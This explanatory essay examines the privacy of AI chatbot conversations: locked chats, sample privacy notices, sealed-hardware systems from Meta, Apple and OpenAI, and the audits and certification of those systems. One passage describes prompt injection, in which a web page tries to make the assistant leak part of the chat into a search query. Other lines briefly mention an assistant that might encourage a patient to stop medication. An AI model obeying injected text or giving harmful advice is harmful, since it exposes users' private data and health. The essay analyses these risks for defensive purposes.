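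Locking a ChatGPT chat can easily suggest that nobody else can read it. The PIN rules strengthen that impression. If a user forgets the PIN and resets it, ChatGPT permanently deletes all the locked chats, and OpenAI's support staff cannot recover them. Data encrypted with a key that only the user holds is also lost if the user loses the key, so a user who knows this might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that OpenAI cannot read a locked chat.

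OpenAI states these limits on its help page, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new Locked Chats feature sounds great for privacy* points out that users have to read the fine print to find them. Apparently no one has published a test of what users think the lock does. A name such as "Hide on this account" would be less attractive but more accurate. The confirmation screen could also state, "OpenAI keeps this chat and may use it as before."

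The lock also does not override OpenAI's safety requirements, so a teenager who locks a chat about self-harm cannot assume that a linked parent won't be alerted.

### Two four-line notices

The following notices are invented examples for the two users. They assume that neither service uses chats for training or advertising. A service that did would have to say so in its notice. The retention periods and alert rules are also assumptions, and a real service would have to replace them with its own.

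The 14-year-old would see this before the first message:

- We keep what you type, and the notes the app makes about you.
- We keep them until you delete them, then for up to 30 days. A court can make us keep them longer or hand them over.
- Our safety staff can read your chats. Your parents can't.
- If we think you could be seriously hurt, we may warn a parent, but we won't show them your chat. If someone else is in danger, we may tell the police. We'll tell you first unless waiting is dangerous.

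The patient would see this:

- We keep this chat in your medical record.
- We keep it for ten years, and you can't delete it. The company that runs the assistant deletes its copy after 30 days.
- Your care team can read it, and the company's engineers can open it to fix a fault. We don't share it with your employer or insurer.
- If you say you've stopped a medicine, the assistant will tell you that it is alerting a nurse, then do so. If a court orders us to hand over the chat, we'll tell you first if the law allows.

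Both notices state what stays private and what does not, because in Ford's trial even a limited promise seemed to work better than no promise. They also name the people who can see the chat, using "the company's engineers" instead of "authorised parties", because patients could not tell whether "authorised parties" included their employer.

The words "seriously hurt" in the teenager's notice leave it unclear whether a parent will hear about the tablets, because stopping some medicines is dangerous within days and stopping others is not. A longer list of examples might help, but no list could cover every medicine. The app could explain the rule again when a teenager mentions stopping a medicine. The ICO recommends short, timely explanations like this, although the teenager would already have disclosed the fact.

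The word "may" is also unsatisfying. "We will warn a parent" would be clearer, but false if the detector missed cases or reviewers dismissed them. A provider that had tested its detector could add the miss rate it measured, for example, "We miss about one case in five." Parents would need to see this figure too.

The patient's notice might discourage some patients from mentioning their tablets. The clinic could reduce this risk by letting patients decide whether to alert the nurse, except in an emergency. The clinic would then receive fewer alerts, but it might hear about more missed tablets if patients felt free to ask about them.

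### Asking users to predict what happens

A signature or a click on "I understand" is poor evidence of understanding. In the ICO's review of financial firms, 75% of those offering savings accounts owned by children required the child to confirm that they had read the privacy information. Only 11% of these firms assessed whether the child could understand it. Fewer than a quarter of all the firms had tested how easily children would understand their notices, and those that had usually used a readability formula.

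The Flesch–Kincaid formula, which firms in the review commonly used, estimates the American school grade needed to read a text from the length of its sentences and words:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The sentence "We may share your data with our partners" has eight words and ten syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade level is 0.39 × 8 + 11.8 × 1.25 − 15.59, or about 2.3. A seven- or eight-year-old could read it, but even an adult could not tell who the partners are. The ICO recommends testing notices on children instead.

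A better test would ask people what will happen in particular situations, as Wu and colleagues did with private browsing and Malki and colleagues did with the delete button. Readers of the two notices might get these questions:

| Situation | Right answer for the 14-year-old | Right answer for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| You delete the chat tonight. Is every copy gone tomorrow? | Not necessarily; it may take 30 days or longer | No, the chat stays in your record |
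| You say you stopped your tablets. Who hears? | Possibly a parent, if the company thinks you could be seriously hurt | A nurse, after the assistant tells you |
| Your parent or employer asks to read the chat. Will they get it? | No | No |
| A court orders a copy. Can you stop the company or clinic by objecting to it? | No | No |

The test should include both events that will happen and events that will not. Otherwise, someone who always expects the worst would get a perfect score. Suppose 80% of patients who read one notice correctly predict that a nurse will hear about the tablets, but 60% wrongly think their employer will too. With another notice, the figures are 75% and 15%. The second notice is better, despite the slightly lower score on the nurse question, because far fewer patients wrongly fear that their employer will find out.

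Researchers should randomly assign people to see different notices, and include a group that sees none, because some people would answer correctly without reading anything. About 80 people in each group would usually be enough to detect an improvement from 60% to 80% correct on one question. Participants should include teenagers and patients who read poorly or are unwell, because healthy adults who take online surveys for money may find the notice much easier to understand. Asking again a week later would show whether people still remember the rules when they next open the app.

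A notice could teach people the rules perfectly and still frighten them into silence, so disclosure matters as well as comprehension. A clinic could test this with volunteers who consent to the comparison and whose pharmacy records show that they have stopped collecting a medicine. It would give them different notices and count how many in each group disclose this to the assistant. This would measure what patients actually disclosed, whereas the students in Ford's study reported only what they thought they would do. The clinic would still have to check separately that the nurse receives the alerts and that the company deletes its copies after 30 days.

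## Can hardware prove that nobody reads the conversation?

The company can tell the patient in a notice whether its engineers can open a chat, but the patient has to take its word for it. Ordinary encryption protects a message on its way to the server and on disk, but in practice a large model can work only on readable text. The server therefore decrypts the message before the model answers. Anyone who administers the server could copy it then, so the patient still has to trust the company.

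A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a server that the hardware isolates so that even the server's owner should not be able to read what runs in it. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that it never releases to the rest of the machine. In remote attestation, the hardware sends a user's device a signed statement of which software is running, so that the device can check the isolation. The device checks the statement against a transparency log, a public list of approved software versions that a company can add to but should not be able to remove versions from.

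Meta uses all of this in WhatsApp. Its system, Private Processing, began in 2025 with message summaries and writing suggestions. On 13 May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, which extends the system to whole conversations with its assistant, Meta AI. Christakis and Peter Swire explain in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* that until then, messages to the assistant reached Meta in readable form, even though WhatsApp encrypted messages between people.

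### One request, step by step

Suppose the patient types "I stopped taking my tablets three weeks ago" into Incognito Chat. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last revised on 20 October 2026, describes how the system handles such a request.

The app first obtains an anonymous credential from Meta, a token showing that the sender has a genuine WhatsApp app without identifying the sender. Meta signs the token in a disguised form, so it cannot recognise the token when the app later uses it. Meta could still single out one user by signing that user's token with a special key, so the app checks each token against keys that another company, Fastly, distributes.

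Next, the app asks for a server through a relay that Fastly also runs. The app encrypts the request so that only Meta's gateway can read it. The relay removes the user's IP address and passes the encrypted request to the gateway, which decrypts it, checks the token and picks a server. Because the gateway does not receive the address, Meta should be unable to steer a particular person to a server it has tampered with.

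The server then has to identify itself. When it started up, a security processor inside its AMD chip computed a hash of the first layer of software. A hash is a short number that stays the same unless the software changes, even by one character. The first layer checks the hash of the next layer before loading it, and so on up to the programs that handle chats. The security processor uses a key unique to that chip to sign a report containing the first hash. The report also covers a random number that the app has just sent, so nobody can replay an old report, and the server's public encryption key, so nobody can attach a genuine report to a different machine. The app checks the signature against AMD's root key, which Meta built into the app.

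The app also checks that Meta has logged the software. Meta submits the hash of each new version to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which dates and signs it. The app will not connect if Cloudflare's signature is missing or too old. Meta also republishes a list of withdrawn versions every three hours, and the app will not connect to any version on it.

The app waits until this point to send the sentence about the tablets. It encrypts the sentence with a temporary key that only the phone and the TEE hold, so Meta's other machines can relay the text but not read it. Inside the TEE, software decrypts the sentence and the model writes a reply. If the work needs several sealed servers, they check one another's attestations before exchanging data. The TEE encrypts the reply before returning it to the phone.

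The TEE then discards the text. Its software has no database and does not write messages to storage. It also switches off a cache that could keep the model's intermediate calculations for later requests. When the patient sends a second message, the phone has to resend the first one with it.

| Step | What it proves | To whom | Whose honesty it still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | The request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app | Meta | Fastly's, in giving every user the same keys |
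| Relay | Nothing, though it hides the user's address | Nobody | Fastly's and Meta's, in not combining their records |
| Attestation | A genuine AMD chip is running software with this hash | The app | AMD's, and NVIDIA's for the graphics chips |
| Log check | Meta has logged this hash | The app and anyone who reads the log | Cloudflare's |
| Encryption | Only the attested server can decrypt the message | The app | Meta's, as author of the app |
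| Answer | The reply comes from that server | The app | Meta's, unless somebody has examined the server software |
| Erasure | Nothing by itself | Nobody | Meta's, unless somebody has examined the server software |

No chip can certify that no copy of a message exists. Users can infer erasure only if the software has no way to store messages, and someone has to read the software to establish that.

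The app is another weak point, because Meta, the company users want protection from, wrote the program that carries out the checks. A dishonest update could skip attestation, or send Meta a copy of the message before encrypting it. Meta would risk detection, since researchers can inspect an app on their own phones far more easily than a server in Meta's data centre.

Cloudflare's log is also simpler than many transparency logs, which link their entries mathematically so that outsiders can detect if someone has removed or altered one. Meta's white paper describes Cloudflare's log in a footnote as "a simple log maintained by a third party", so users have to rely on Cloudflare to keep it intact.

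The relay may protect less than users expect. Christakis and Swire, working from the March version of the white paper, say Meta's gateway receives encrypted data without the user's identity. But under the October version, the relay may be used only for choosing a server. Depending on the feature, the encrypted chat may then travel directly over Meta's network, where the company may see the user's IP address. Meta could learn that someone at the patient's address was using the assistant at two in the morning, but not what they wrote.

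All this makes Private Processing weaker than the encryption WhatsApp uses between two people, whose keys exist only on their own devices. With Private Processing, one end of the encrypted connection is inside Meta's data centre. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that users of systems like this still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the systems that monitor abuse.

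### Software that passes every check can still leak

Attestation identifies software but does not show that it is harmless. Suppose Meta wrote a version that forwarded every message containing the word "tablets" to an outside address, and logged that version in the usual way. Its hash would match the log, so the app would connect. But Meta would leave evidence, because phones reject any version that Meta has not logged. The log therefore raises p, the chance of discovery in the earlier discussion of penalties, as long as somebody examines what Meta logs.

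Meta promises to release its programs to eligible researchers, and outside auditors have examined earlier versions. Meta can delay the release of security fixes it received under confidentiality agreements, typically for up to 90 days. It also updates the underlying system weekly, so a researcher who spends a month examining one version will finish several versions behind.

The models and their system prompts stay private. The log contains their hashes, so outsiders can tell that Meta has changed a prompt but not what it changed. Meta points out that the models and prompts contain no executable code, but they still affect confidentiality because they influence what the assistant looks up on the web.

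A web search has to leave the TEE. The model writes a query based on the user's message and the relevant earlier conversation, and the TEE sends it as plain text to Meta's ordinary systems, which pass it to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and allows up to five queries per message. The patient's sentence about the tablets has 43 characters, so it would fit into a single query.

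Meta does not link these queries to the user's identity, but a rare diagnosis and the name of a small town could identify someone anyway. Users can turn web search off. They can also see the exact queries the assistant sent, but only after Meta and the search company have received them.

Meta's engineers also need to find out when something breaks. They cannot log in to a sealed server, so the TEE sends out approved types of error message, numerical counts and a limited set of diagnostics. Attestation covers the filters that select the error messages, but a carelessly written filter could still let through part of a chat without the phone detecting anything wrong.

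### Breaking into the hardware

When Meta first described the system in April 2025, it acknowledged that researchers had repeatedly found ways around the protections of TEEs. Some attacks require control of the ordinary software on the same server. The attacker might exploit a flaw in how that software exchanges data with the sealed part, or use a side-channel attack, which infers secrets from side effects such as patterns in the processor's use of its caches. AMD says its technology is not designed to prevent some side-channel attacks.

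Other attacks require physical access to the machine. *TEE.fail* (2026), which Christakis and Swire cite, placed equipment on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. A stranger on the internet could not do this, but the company that owns the data centre controls both the machines and their ordinary software, and it is the party a TEE is supposed to keep out. The published attacks are therefore most relevant to the claim that "not even Meta" can read a chat.

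An attacker who extracted a chip's signing key might be able to make an unsealed computer look like a sealed one. Meta logs the identities of its authorised servers, which should prevent anyone from using a key taken from a machine elsewhere. The company's threat model leaves out attacks in which a hardware manufacturer takes part.

Graphics chips do most of a model's calculations, and the NVIDIA chips that Meta uses do not encrypt their main memory. They also do not encrypt the link between chips when a model runs on several of them. To protect this link, Meta relies partly on its high speed and on the lack of commercial equipment for tapping it. That may deter a curious technician, but a government could probably afford to build its own equipment. Meta is considering newer chips that encrypt the link.

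Random routing makes it hard for an attacker who has compromised a single server to target a particular user. Suppose Meta had 1,000 servers and an insider had compromised one of them. Each of the patient's chats would have a 0.1% chance of reaching that server, and after 100 chats there would be only about a 10% chance that any had. The insider would probably wait a long time to read one of this patient's chats, but could immediately start reading a thousandth of all chats.

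The arrangement also depends on cryptography. If someone could forge AMD's and Cloudflare's signatures, they could pass off an ordinary server as a sealed one. If someone could work out the temporary keys, they could read any encrypted traffic they had recorded, including chats the TEE had already erased.

Meta's white paper specifies an elliptic-curve key for the certificate that each sealed server presents to the phone. A large enough quantum computer could break such keys, and newer American standards are designed to resist these attacks. Meta could replace the parts it wrote by updating its servers and the app, but AMD's signing keys depend on secrets built into the chips, so changing those keys might take longer.

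### Apple's servers and other companies' chips

Apple announced a similar system, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone to process itself. Apple promises that it does not keep the data after answering, that nobody can link a request to a user, and that outsiders can check both claims.

*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) tests how far outsiders can examine Apple's system. The researchers analysed the software on the user's side and built a tool that sent more than 40,000 requests to Apple's servers. The user-side software followed Apple's published protocol except in how it used one-time tokens, which should help prevent Apple from linking requests to a user. The researchers concluded that some design choices could unintentionally expose private information. After they reported this, Apple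 clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or its checks.

They also found that Apple's compiled programs are hard to inspect. The files lack the labels that would help a reader work out what each part does, and outsiders cannot build an identical program from source code and compare its hash with Apple's. A researcher who wants to know what a logged version does has to work backwards from machine instructions, which takes time and skill, so fewer people are likely to do it.

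The answers to the test requests did not depend on earlier requests, which is consistent with Apple's promise to store nothing. But a hidden copy of the requests would not have changed the answers, so this kind of test could not detect one.

Apple designed both the chips and the software in its original Private Cloud Compute servers, so users rely on Apple both to keep its promise and to prove that it has, whereas Meta's attestations carry AMD's signature. Apple has reportedly extended the system to NVIDIA hardware in Google's data centres. In *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a post on Apple's forum, a developer asks how users could verify where Apple had processed a request, and whether data would remain "unreachable even by Apple" on every manufacturer's hardware.

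A dishonest Apple might need help from NVIDIA or Google to read a chat on their equipment. But using that equipment would also expose users to mistakes in NVIDIA's chips and to intruders in Google's buildings.

### OpenAI's pilot for businesses

OpenAI has only begun to test its version, Private Inference. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Sam Altman announced a pilot with a small group of business customers on 25 November. The system keeps their prompts and replies encrypted while isolated hardware processes them, and customers are supposed to be able to verify that hardware. OpenAI has not given a date for general release. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, says OpenAI calls the product an alpha, or early test version, and has not published a price.

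The pilot does not help a 14-year-old who uses ordinary ChatGPT. It could help the patient only if the clinic took part, and even then the clinic's software might store the chat where staff could read it. OpenAI has advertised for engineers to build private processing and storage for ChatGPT and future consumer devices. It appears to be planning something for ordinary users, but the advertisement does not commit it to a release.

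### What users and providers give up

Incognito Chat loses the conversation when the user leaves it. A patient who returns a week later has to explain again which medicine they stopped and why. ChatGPT's temporary chats have a similar drawback and protect the user less, because OpenAI still receives the text in readable form.

Christakis and Swire suggest that the user's device might store the memory instead. The phone already sends the earlier part of a conversation with each new message, so it could probably send saved notes the same way. Meta still couldn't read the notes, but a brother who borrowed the phone might be able to.

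Meta also gives up the ability to train on the chats, because it cannot read them. Christakis and Swire think this also prevents Meta from using the chats for advertising, although the company does not address this explicitly. They expect Meta to learn about bad answers mainly from users who choose to report them, since a report sends the company a readable copy of that exchange.

A company can also stop offering a sealed service. In May 2026, the same month it announced Incognito Chat, Meta removed optional end-to-end encryption from Instagram's direct messages, saying very few people had used it. If Meta withdrew Incognito Chat, it would still be unable to read chats the TEE had already erased, so users would only have to notice the change before typing anything new.

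A court order would also apply only to future chats, since Meta has no old ones to preserve. If a court told Meta to start storing chats, the company would have to log new software or abandon the seal, and researchers could notice either change.

### Safety checks on chats that nobody can read

A provider that cannot read a chat also cannot see that the user is in danger. Some safety checks can still run inside the TEE. Christakis and Swire describe how the model can refuse a request, while separate programs called classifiers look for harmful content and can block a reply. Models generally direct users who talk about suicide or self-harm to sources of help. The system can also temporarily block someone who keeps trying to get around the checks.

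Meta sees none of this, because a refusal is encrypted before it leaves the TEE, like any other reply. The company also hides how much data passes between the main program and the classifiers, because the amount might offer clues to what the classifiers found.

As on an ordinary server, these checks can miss an ambiguous request, a real plan presented as fiction, or a harmful aim that emerges gradually over many messages. The seal makes detection harder because the software cannot compare today's chat with last week's, and no trained reviewer can look at doubtful cases. In the made-up example of parental alerts above, human review raised the share of correct alerts from 8% to 62%. A sealed system that alerted parents without reviewers would either send many more false alarms or miss more teenagers in danger.

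Software in a TEE could send a parent a warning without including any of the chat, as OpenAI's reviewers do now. The parent would then know about the conversation even though nobody had read it. Proof that nobody can read the chat therefore only partly answers a 14-year-old who asks, "Will you tell anyone?" The answer also depends on what the software is programmed to send out. Attestation can hold the software to that programming, but a teenager would still need it explained.

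The seal also changes who is likely to be held responsible when something goes wrong. Lawsuits such as those over Tumbler Ridge depend on what the provider knew or should have known, and a provider that cannot read the chats has few records that could be used against it. Christakis and Swire call this effect "no knowledge, no liability". Plaintiffs could still argue that the company should have foreseen the danger, so Christakis and Swire expect the dispute to shift to the system's design, such as how the company trained the model to refuse and where it set the classifiers' thresholds. Meta's log might provide some evidence, because it has an entry for the thresholds of what the company calls integrity checks.

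Christakis and Swire expect law-enforcement agencies to object that sealed chats will prevent providers from reporting violent users. They reply that investigators can still use location records, device data and cloud backups, and that most of the people whose chats would otherwise be readable are of no interest to the police. This reply is fairly strong for criminal investigations, where other evidence often exists, but weaker for a teenager who has mentioned suicide only to a chatbot, because location records would not reveal the risk.

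These chats also differ from encrypted messages between two people because Meta's own product writes half of the conversation. If the model encouraged a patient to stop taking a medicine, Meta would have no copy of the advice unless the patient reported it. The company could test the model in advance, but it could not search past chats to find how many other patients had received the same advice.

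### Sending out a warning without the text

OpenAI is trying to detect misuse across several conversations without letting its staff read them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing in August for business customers with "zero data retention", which means OpenAI does not keep their prompts or replies after processing a request. OpenAI's existing checks for these customers examined each interaction separately, so they could miss someone who split a dangerous project into questions that each looked harmless.

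Private Safety Processing looks for patterns across related interactions while the text stays on the customer's systems. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the text on OpenAI's systems, encrypted with keys the customer controls. When automated checks find a problem, OpenAI receives only its category and severity, while the customer receives the full alert. Customers who think an alert is mistaken can investigate it themselves and appeal, but they may have to show OpenAI the private text to make their case.

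If the patient's clinic used this system, the clinic would receive the full alert. The system would hide the patient's words from OpenAI's staff but not from the clinic's, and a patient embarrassed about missing tablets may want the opposite. The system is also designed to detect misuse of the model, so it might not respond to missed tablets.

OpenAI also makes exceptions. It keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and its staff review them, because US law requires the company to report such material. Its developer terms also let it place a customer under "Safety Retention" for particular models when this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI may then keep text that its classifiers flag and let staff read it. It must notify the customer in writing beforehand, but the customer here is the clinic, so the patient would find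 out only if the clinic passed the notice on.

Another version, "Private Retention", keeps text in encrypted logs on systems that OpenAI manages and excludes it from human review "unless required by applicable law". That exception suggests somebody could open at least some of the records if the law required it. A clinic using this version would be wrong to tell patients that "OpenAI keeps nothing", though its staff could reasonably believe that because of the word "private" in the name.

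Anthropic required business customers who wanted to use Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In September it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the data in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. 凤凰网 reports that automated monitoring sends its findings directly to the customer and that Anthropic's staff do not need to read the data. As with OpenAI's system, the customer becomes the one who can read the text and must decide how to respond to an alert.

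Neither arrangement is meant for private users. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes zero data retention as an option for eligible API customers, who connect their own software to OpenAI's models. A private user has no security department to receive the full alert, so a consumer version would have to send it to someone else or not send it at all.

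In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that encryption, TEEs and attestation can improve both safety and privacy, and that safety does not require broad access to users' data. This is most convincing for misuse such as cyberattacks, where knowing only the category and severity may be enough for the provider to suspend an account. But a nurse who receives the alert "medication, high severity" knows much less about how to help. She would have to ask the patient which tablets they had stopped and when, and the patient could decide not to tell her.

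## Who can check a promise on behalf of users?

Sealed hardware lets a phone confirm which software a server is running, but someone still has to read that software. A patient or a 14-year-old has to rely on others to do that. Security auditors, certification bodies, regulators and outside researchers all do some of the checking.

| Checker | Access | Who usually pays | Independence from the provider | How long a finding holds |
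|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security auditor | Source code and test systems, by agreement | The provider | The provider sets the scope and often decides whether to publish | Until the code changes, perhaps within weeks |
| Certification scheme | Mainly the provider's documents and answers | The provider, through fees | The scheme loses income if it expels a member | Often a year on paper |
| Regulator | Documents and testimony it can demand by law | Taxpayers | High, though priorities change with governments | Describes past conduct, but an order can last for years |
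| Researchers running black-box tests | Whatever a customer can see | Universities, grants, campaign groups | Usually high, though some want publicity | Until the product changes, but others can repeat the test |

A black-box test uses a product as a customer would, without access to its internals. It can expose a broken promise, as when ChatGPT repeated details that Jarin and colleagues had deleted two days earlier. But, like the test requests to Apple's servers, it cannot detect a stored copy that never affects the answers. An auditor who has the source code can look for code that would make such a copy. A regulator can demand the same source code, but usually starts investigating only after a complaint or a news story.

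*Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024) also distinguishes reviewers who report both strengths and weaknesses from those who report only flaws. If a bug hunter publishes nothing, users can't tell whether the system is sound or nobody examined it. A full audit report lists what the auditors examined, so readers can at least see what they left out.

### Two audits of one system

Meta hired two security firms, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, to examine WhatsApp's Private Processing before its launch in 2025. At that stage it only summarised messages.

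*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the Trail of Bits review. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on it between 3 and 28 February 2025: two on the design, six on Meta's deployed system, and four on the code. They had the source code and access to the machines, and tried running the sealed software on a host they had modified to attack it. In April and May they spent another five engineer-days checking Meta's fixes.

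*Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues at NCC Group, 2025) reports 115 person-days of work, nearly twice as many as the other review. Most of that time went to reading source code.

Neither firm found signs that Meta kept messages after processing them, but both found weaknesses that a hostile insider might have used to read messages or single out a user.

| | Trail of Bits | NCC Group |
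|---|---|---|
| Findings | 28 | 21 |
| High severity | 8 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 |
| Low | 4 | 14 |
| Informational | 12 | 4 |
| Fully fixed | 16 | 16 |
| Partly fixed | 4 | 0 |
| Not fixed, or risk accepted | 8 | 5 |

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains four of the high-severity flaws. In the first, the server loaded a settings file after the hardware had computed the hash that identifies its software. An insider could have added a line to that file to load hostile code that copied every message to another server, and the phone would still have received a valid attestation.

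The second flaw involved the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system. The hash did not cover these either, so an attacker could have added a fake device and given it access to protected memory. The third flaw was that the phone accepted the security patch level reported by the AMD firmware instead of checking AMD's signed certificate, so old firmware with known holes could have passed as up to date.

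The fourth flaw was that attestations did not include a fresh random number from the phone, so an attacker who had once stolen a server's attestation and keys could have reused them indefinitely on a fake server anywhere. Because of this finding, servers now include the phone's random number in each attestation, and the phone checks that it matches.

Meta repaired all four before launch, but only partly repaired two other high-severity flaws. First, a phone could not tell whether the AMD chip signing an attestation belonged to Meta, so an attacker might have used a chip whose keys they had extracted elsewhere. Meta began publishing a list of authorised chips, but it trusts the identity each chip presents when first added. Hess and colleagues point out that this does not rule out earlier tampering with the chip. Second, outsiders could not build an identical copy of the server software from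 source code, so reading the code was not enough to fully verify the software.

Trail of Bits rated the eight unrepaired issues as low severity or informational. For example, the size of an encrypted reply could reveal a little about its content, and WhatsApp's logging on the phone had no mechanism to exclude sensitive technical data. Meta gave written reasons for leaving each issue unrepaired, and Trail of Bits published those reasons.

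### How much did the auditors miss?

At least five flaws seem to appear in both reports, though the firms often disagreed about how serious they were.

| Flaw | Hess and colleagues | Bakos Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The attestation did not cover a settings file | High | Low |
| The phone did not check the firmware version against AMD's certificate | High | Low |
| The phone could not tell whether the chip belonged to Meta | High | Low |
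| Meta could give one user a distinctive encryption key | Medium | Medium |
| An old software version with known holes could stay in use | Informational | Medium |

NCC Group found that the attestation did not cover the settings file and warned that someone could change network addresses in it undetected. Trail of Bits found that someone could use the file to load hostile code. A clinic that had read only NCC Group's report would have thought the problem minor.

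heise online's *Writing Help* adds the two lists together and gives a total of 49 vulnerabilities, which counts the shared ones twice. The overlap is more useful as a hint of how many flaws neither firm found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same formula applies to two lists of flaws:

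estimated total = (first list × second list) / flaws on both lists

With five shared flaws, the estimated total is 28 × 21 / 5, or about 118 flaws, of which the two firms found 44. If a closer comparison showed that both firms had found eight of the same flaws, the estimated total would fall to about 74, of which they would have found 41.

These totals are very rough. The formula assumes that both teams worked independently, had the same scope and could find every flaw equally easily, but their scopes differed. Many of the findings were also recommendations for good practice, not ways to read a message. Still, two skilled teams with access to the source code produced mostly different lists, so a third team would probably have found more.

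### What neither firm examined

Trail of Bits and NCC Group both excluded the outside companies that the system depends on, so they did not examine Fastly's relay, Cloudflare's log, or the firmware from AMD and NVIDIA. Trail of Bits also did not attempt physical tampering or analyse physical side channels. NCC Group considered physical attacks improbable because they need access to the machine, custom tools, rare skills and possibly luck.

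Both firms also treated secret cooperation between Meta and Fastly or Cloudflare as a risk that the system cannot technically prevent. Bakos Lang and colleagues observe that Fastly and Cloudflare have contracts with Meta but owe no contractual duty to WhatsApp's users. Users rely instead on the damage that the two companies' reputations would suffer if anyone discovered their part in an attack.

Neither audit covered Incognito Chat, which Meta announced more than a year later, and this is the largest gap for a patient typing into WhatsApp today. The audited summariser could not search the web. NCC Group did not consider it seriously at risk from prompt injection, in which text tricks a model into following somebody else's instructions, because the model had no access to sensitive functions. Incognito Chat can search the web, so an attacker could use a web page to try to make the model put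 part of the conversation into its next query. Meta says this kind of attack is one reason it limits the number of queries per message.

WABetaInfo's *Mark Zuckerberg announces Incognito Chat with Meta AI on WhatsApp* nevertheless cited the two 2025 audits as evidence that Incognito Chat was secure. Meta would have replaced the base software about 60 times between the end of Trail of Bits' main review and that announcement, at the weekly pace it now describes. Much of the audited design remains in use, and the repairs may well have survived every update, but the 2025 audits cannot be used to confirm that they did.

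Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) promised that independent researchers would be able to "continuously verify" the system. In May 2026 the security firm Secorizon examined the public log, which has a separate section for each type of software. Each section has a counter that should rise every time Cloudflare signs a new entry. According to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat*, Secorizon found 30 of the 40 counters it examined at their starting value and the other ten not set up. TechRepublic questions whether the outside check was working at the time, but does not treat the finding as evidence that Meta could read chats. Secorizon did not need Meta's permission to examine the log, so others can do the same.

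Reviewers could keep their findings useful for longer by tying them to exact software versions. *Confidential Computing Transparency* proposes that each reviewer sign a certificate identifying what they examined, which a user's device could then check along with the attestation. The device would immediately detect an update without a certificate. Similarly, Hess and colleagues recommend that when Meta has to delay publishing a security fix, a hired reviewer examine the change and publicly report the result. Reviewing every update could be practical. If each weekly update took two days to review, a year's reviews would take 104 days, slightly less than NCC Group's single audit.

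### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Meta paid both firms, but they still reported serious flaws and let readers see which ones Meta had not fixed. Reputation probably helps, since a security firm that missed an obvious flaw would find it harder to sell its next audit. A paid audit also gives the provider a chance to fix flaws before anyone exploits them, which a hostile outside test may not.

The public normally sees only the audits that a company agrees to release. Trail of Bits' report, for example, is public at Meta's request. Suppose each auditor has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. If a provider hires three auditors separately, there is a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) that at least one will miss it, and the provider can publish only that report. The published report could therefore mislead users even if every auditor was honest. There is no evidence that Meta did this, but users can't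 rule it out for any provider unless the provider announces each audit before it begins.

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

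The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund alone. Chimney smoke is also easier to measure twice than access to a chat. But a similar arrangement could work for AI, with all providers paying into a fund that a regulator uses to assign auditors and repeat a sample of their checks.

Even when a regulator orders an audit, the company may be able to choose the auditor. A 2011 settlement with the FTC required Facebook to obtain regular outside assessments of its privacy programme. Facebook used the accounting firm PwC, which concluded in 2017 that the company's privacy controls had been effective over the previous two years. During that period, Facebook learned that a researcher had passed data on millions of users to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

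Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, under voluntary commitments made to the White House. The reported agreement covers safety teams, auditors and internal controls but does not specifically include a privacy audit. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. They could still require checks on who reads chats and whether deletion works, but users cannot yet count on that.

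### Why can a seal mislead?

Few patients will read a 118-page audit report, so a certification scheme reduces the result to a seal. The seal helps only if the scheme checks its members and removes those that fail.

A seal can also attract the wrong companies, a problem economists call adverse selection. A well-known firm with a good reputation gains little from a seal, while a doubtful firm may gain a lot. If the scheme's standards are easy to meet, the doubtful firms will be keener to join.

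In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) looked for adverse selection among websites certified by TRUSTe, an American company that sold privacy seals. He compared a list of certified sites with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and unwanted software. About 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of the other sites tested. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less if it had the seal.

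Nearly 95% of the certified sites still passed, and SiteAdvisor did not test what TRUSTe certified, which was that they followed their privacy policies. Edelman also found that sites with a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, which had stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average. His results are therefore stronger evidence against lax schemes than against seals in general.

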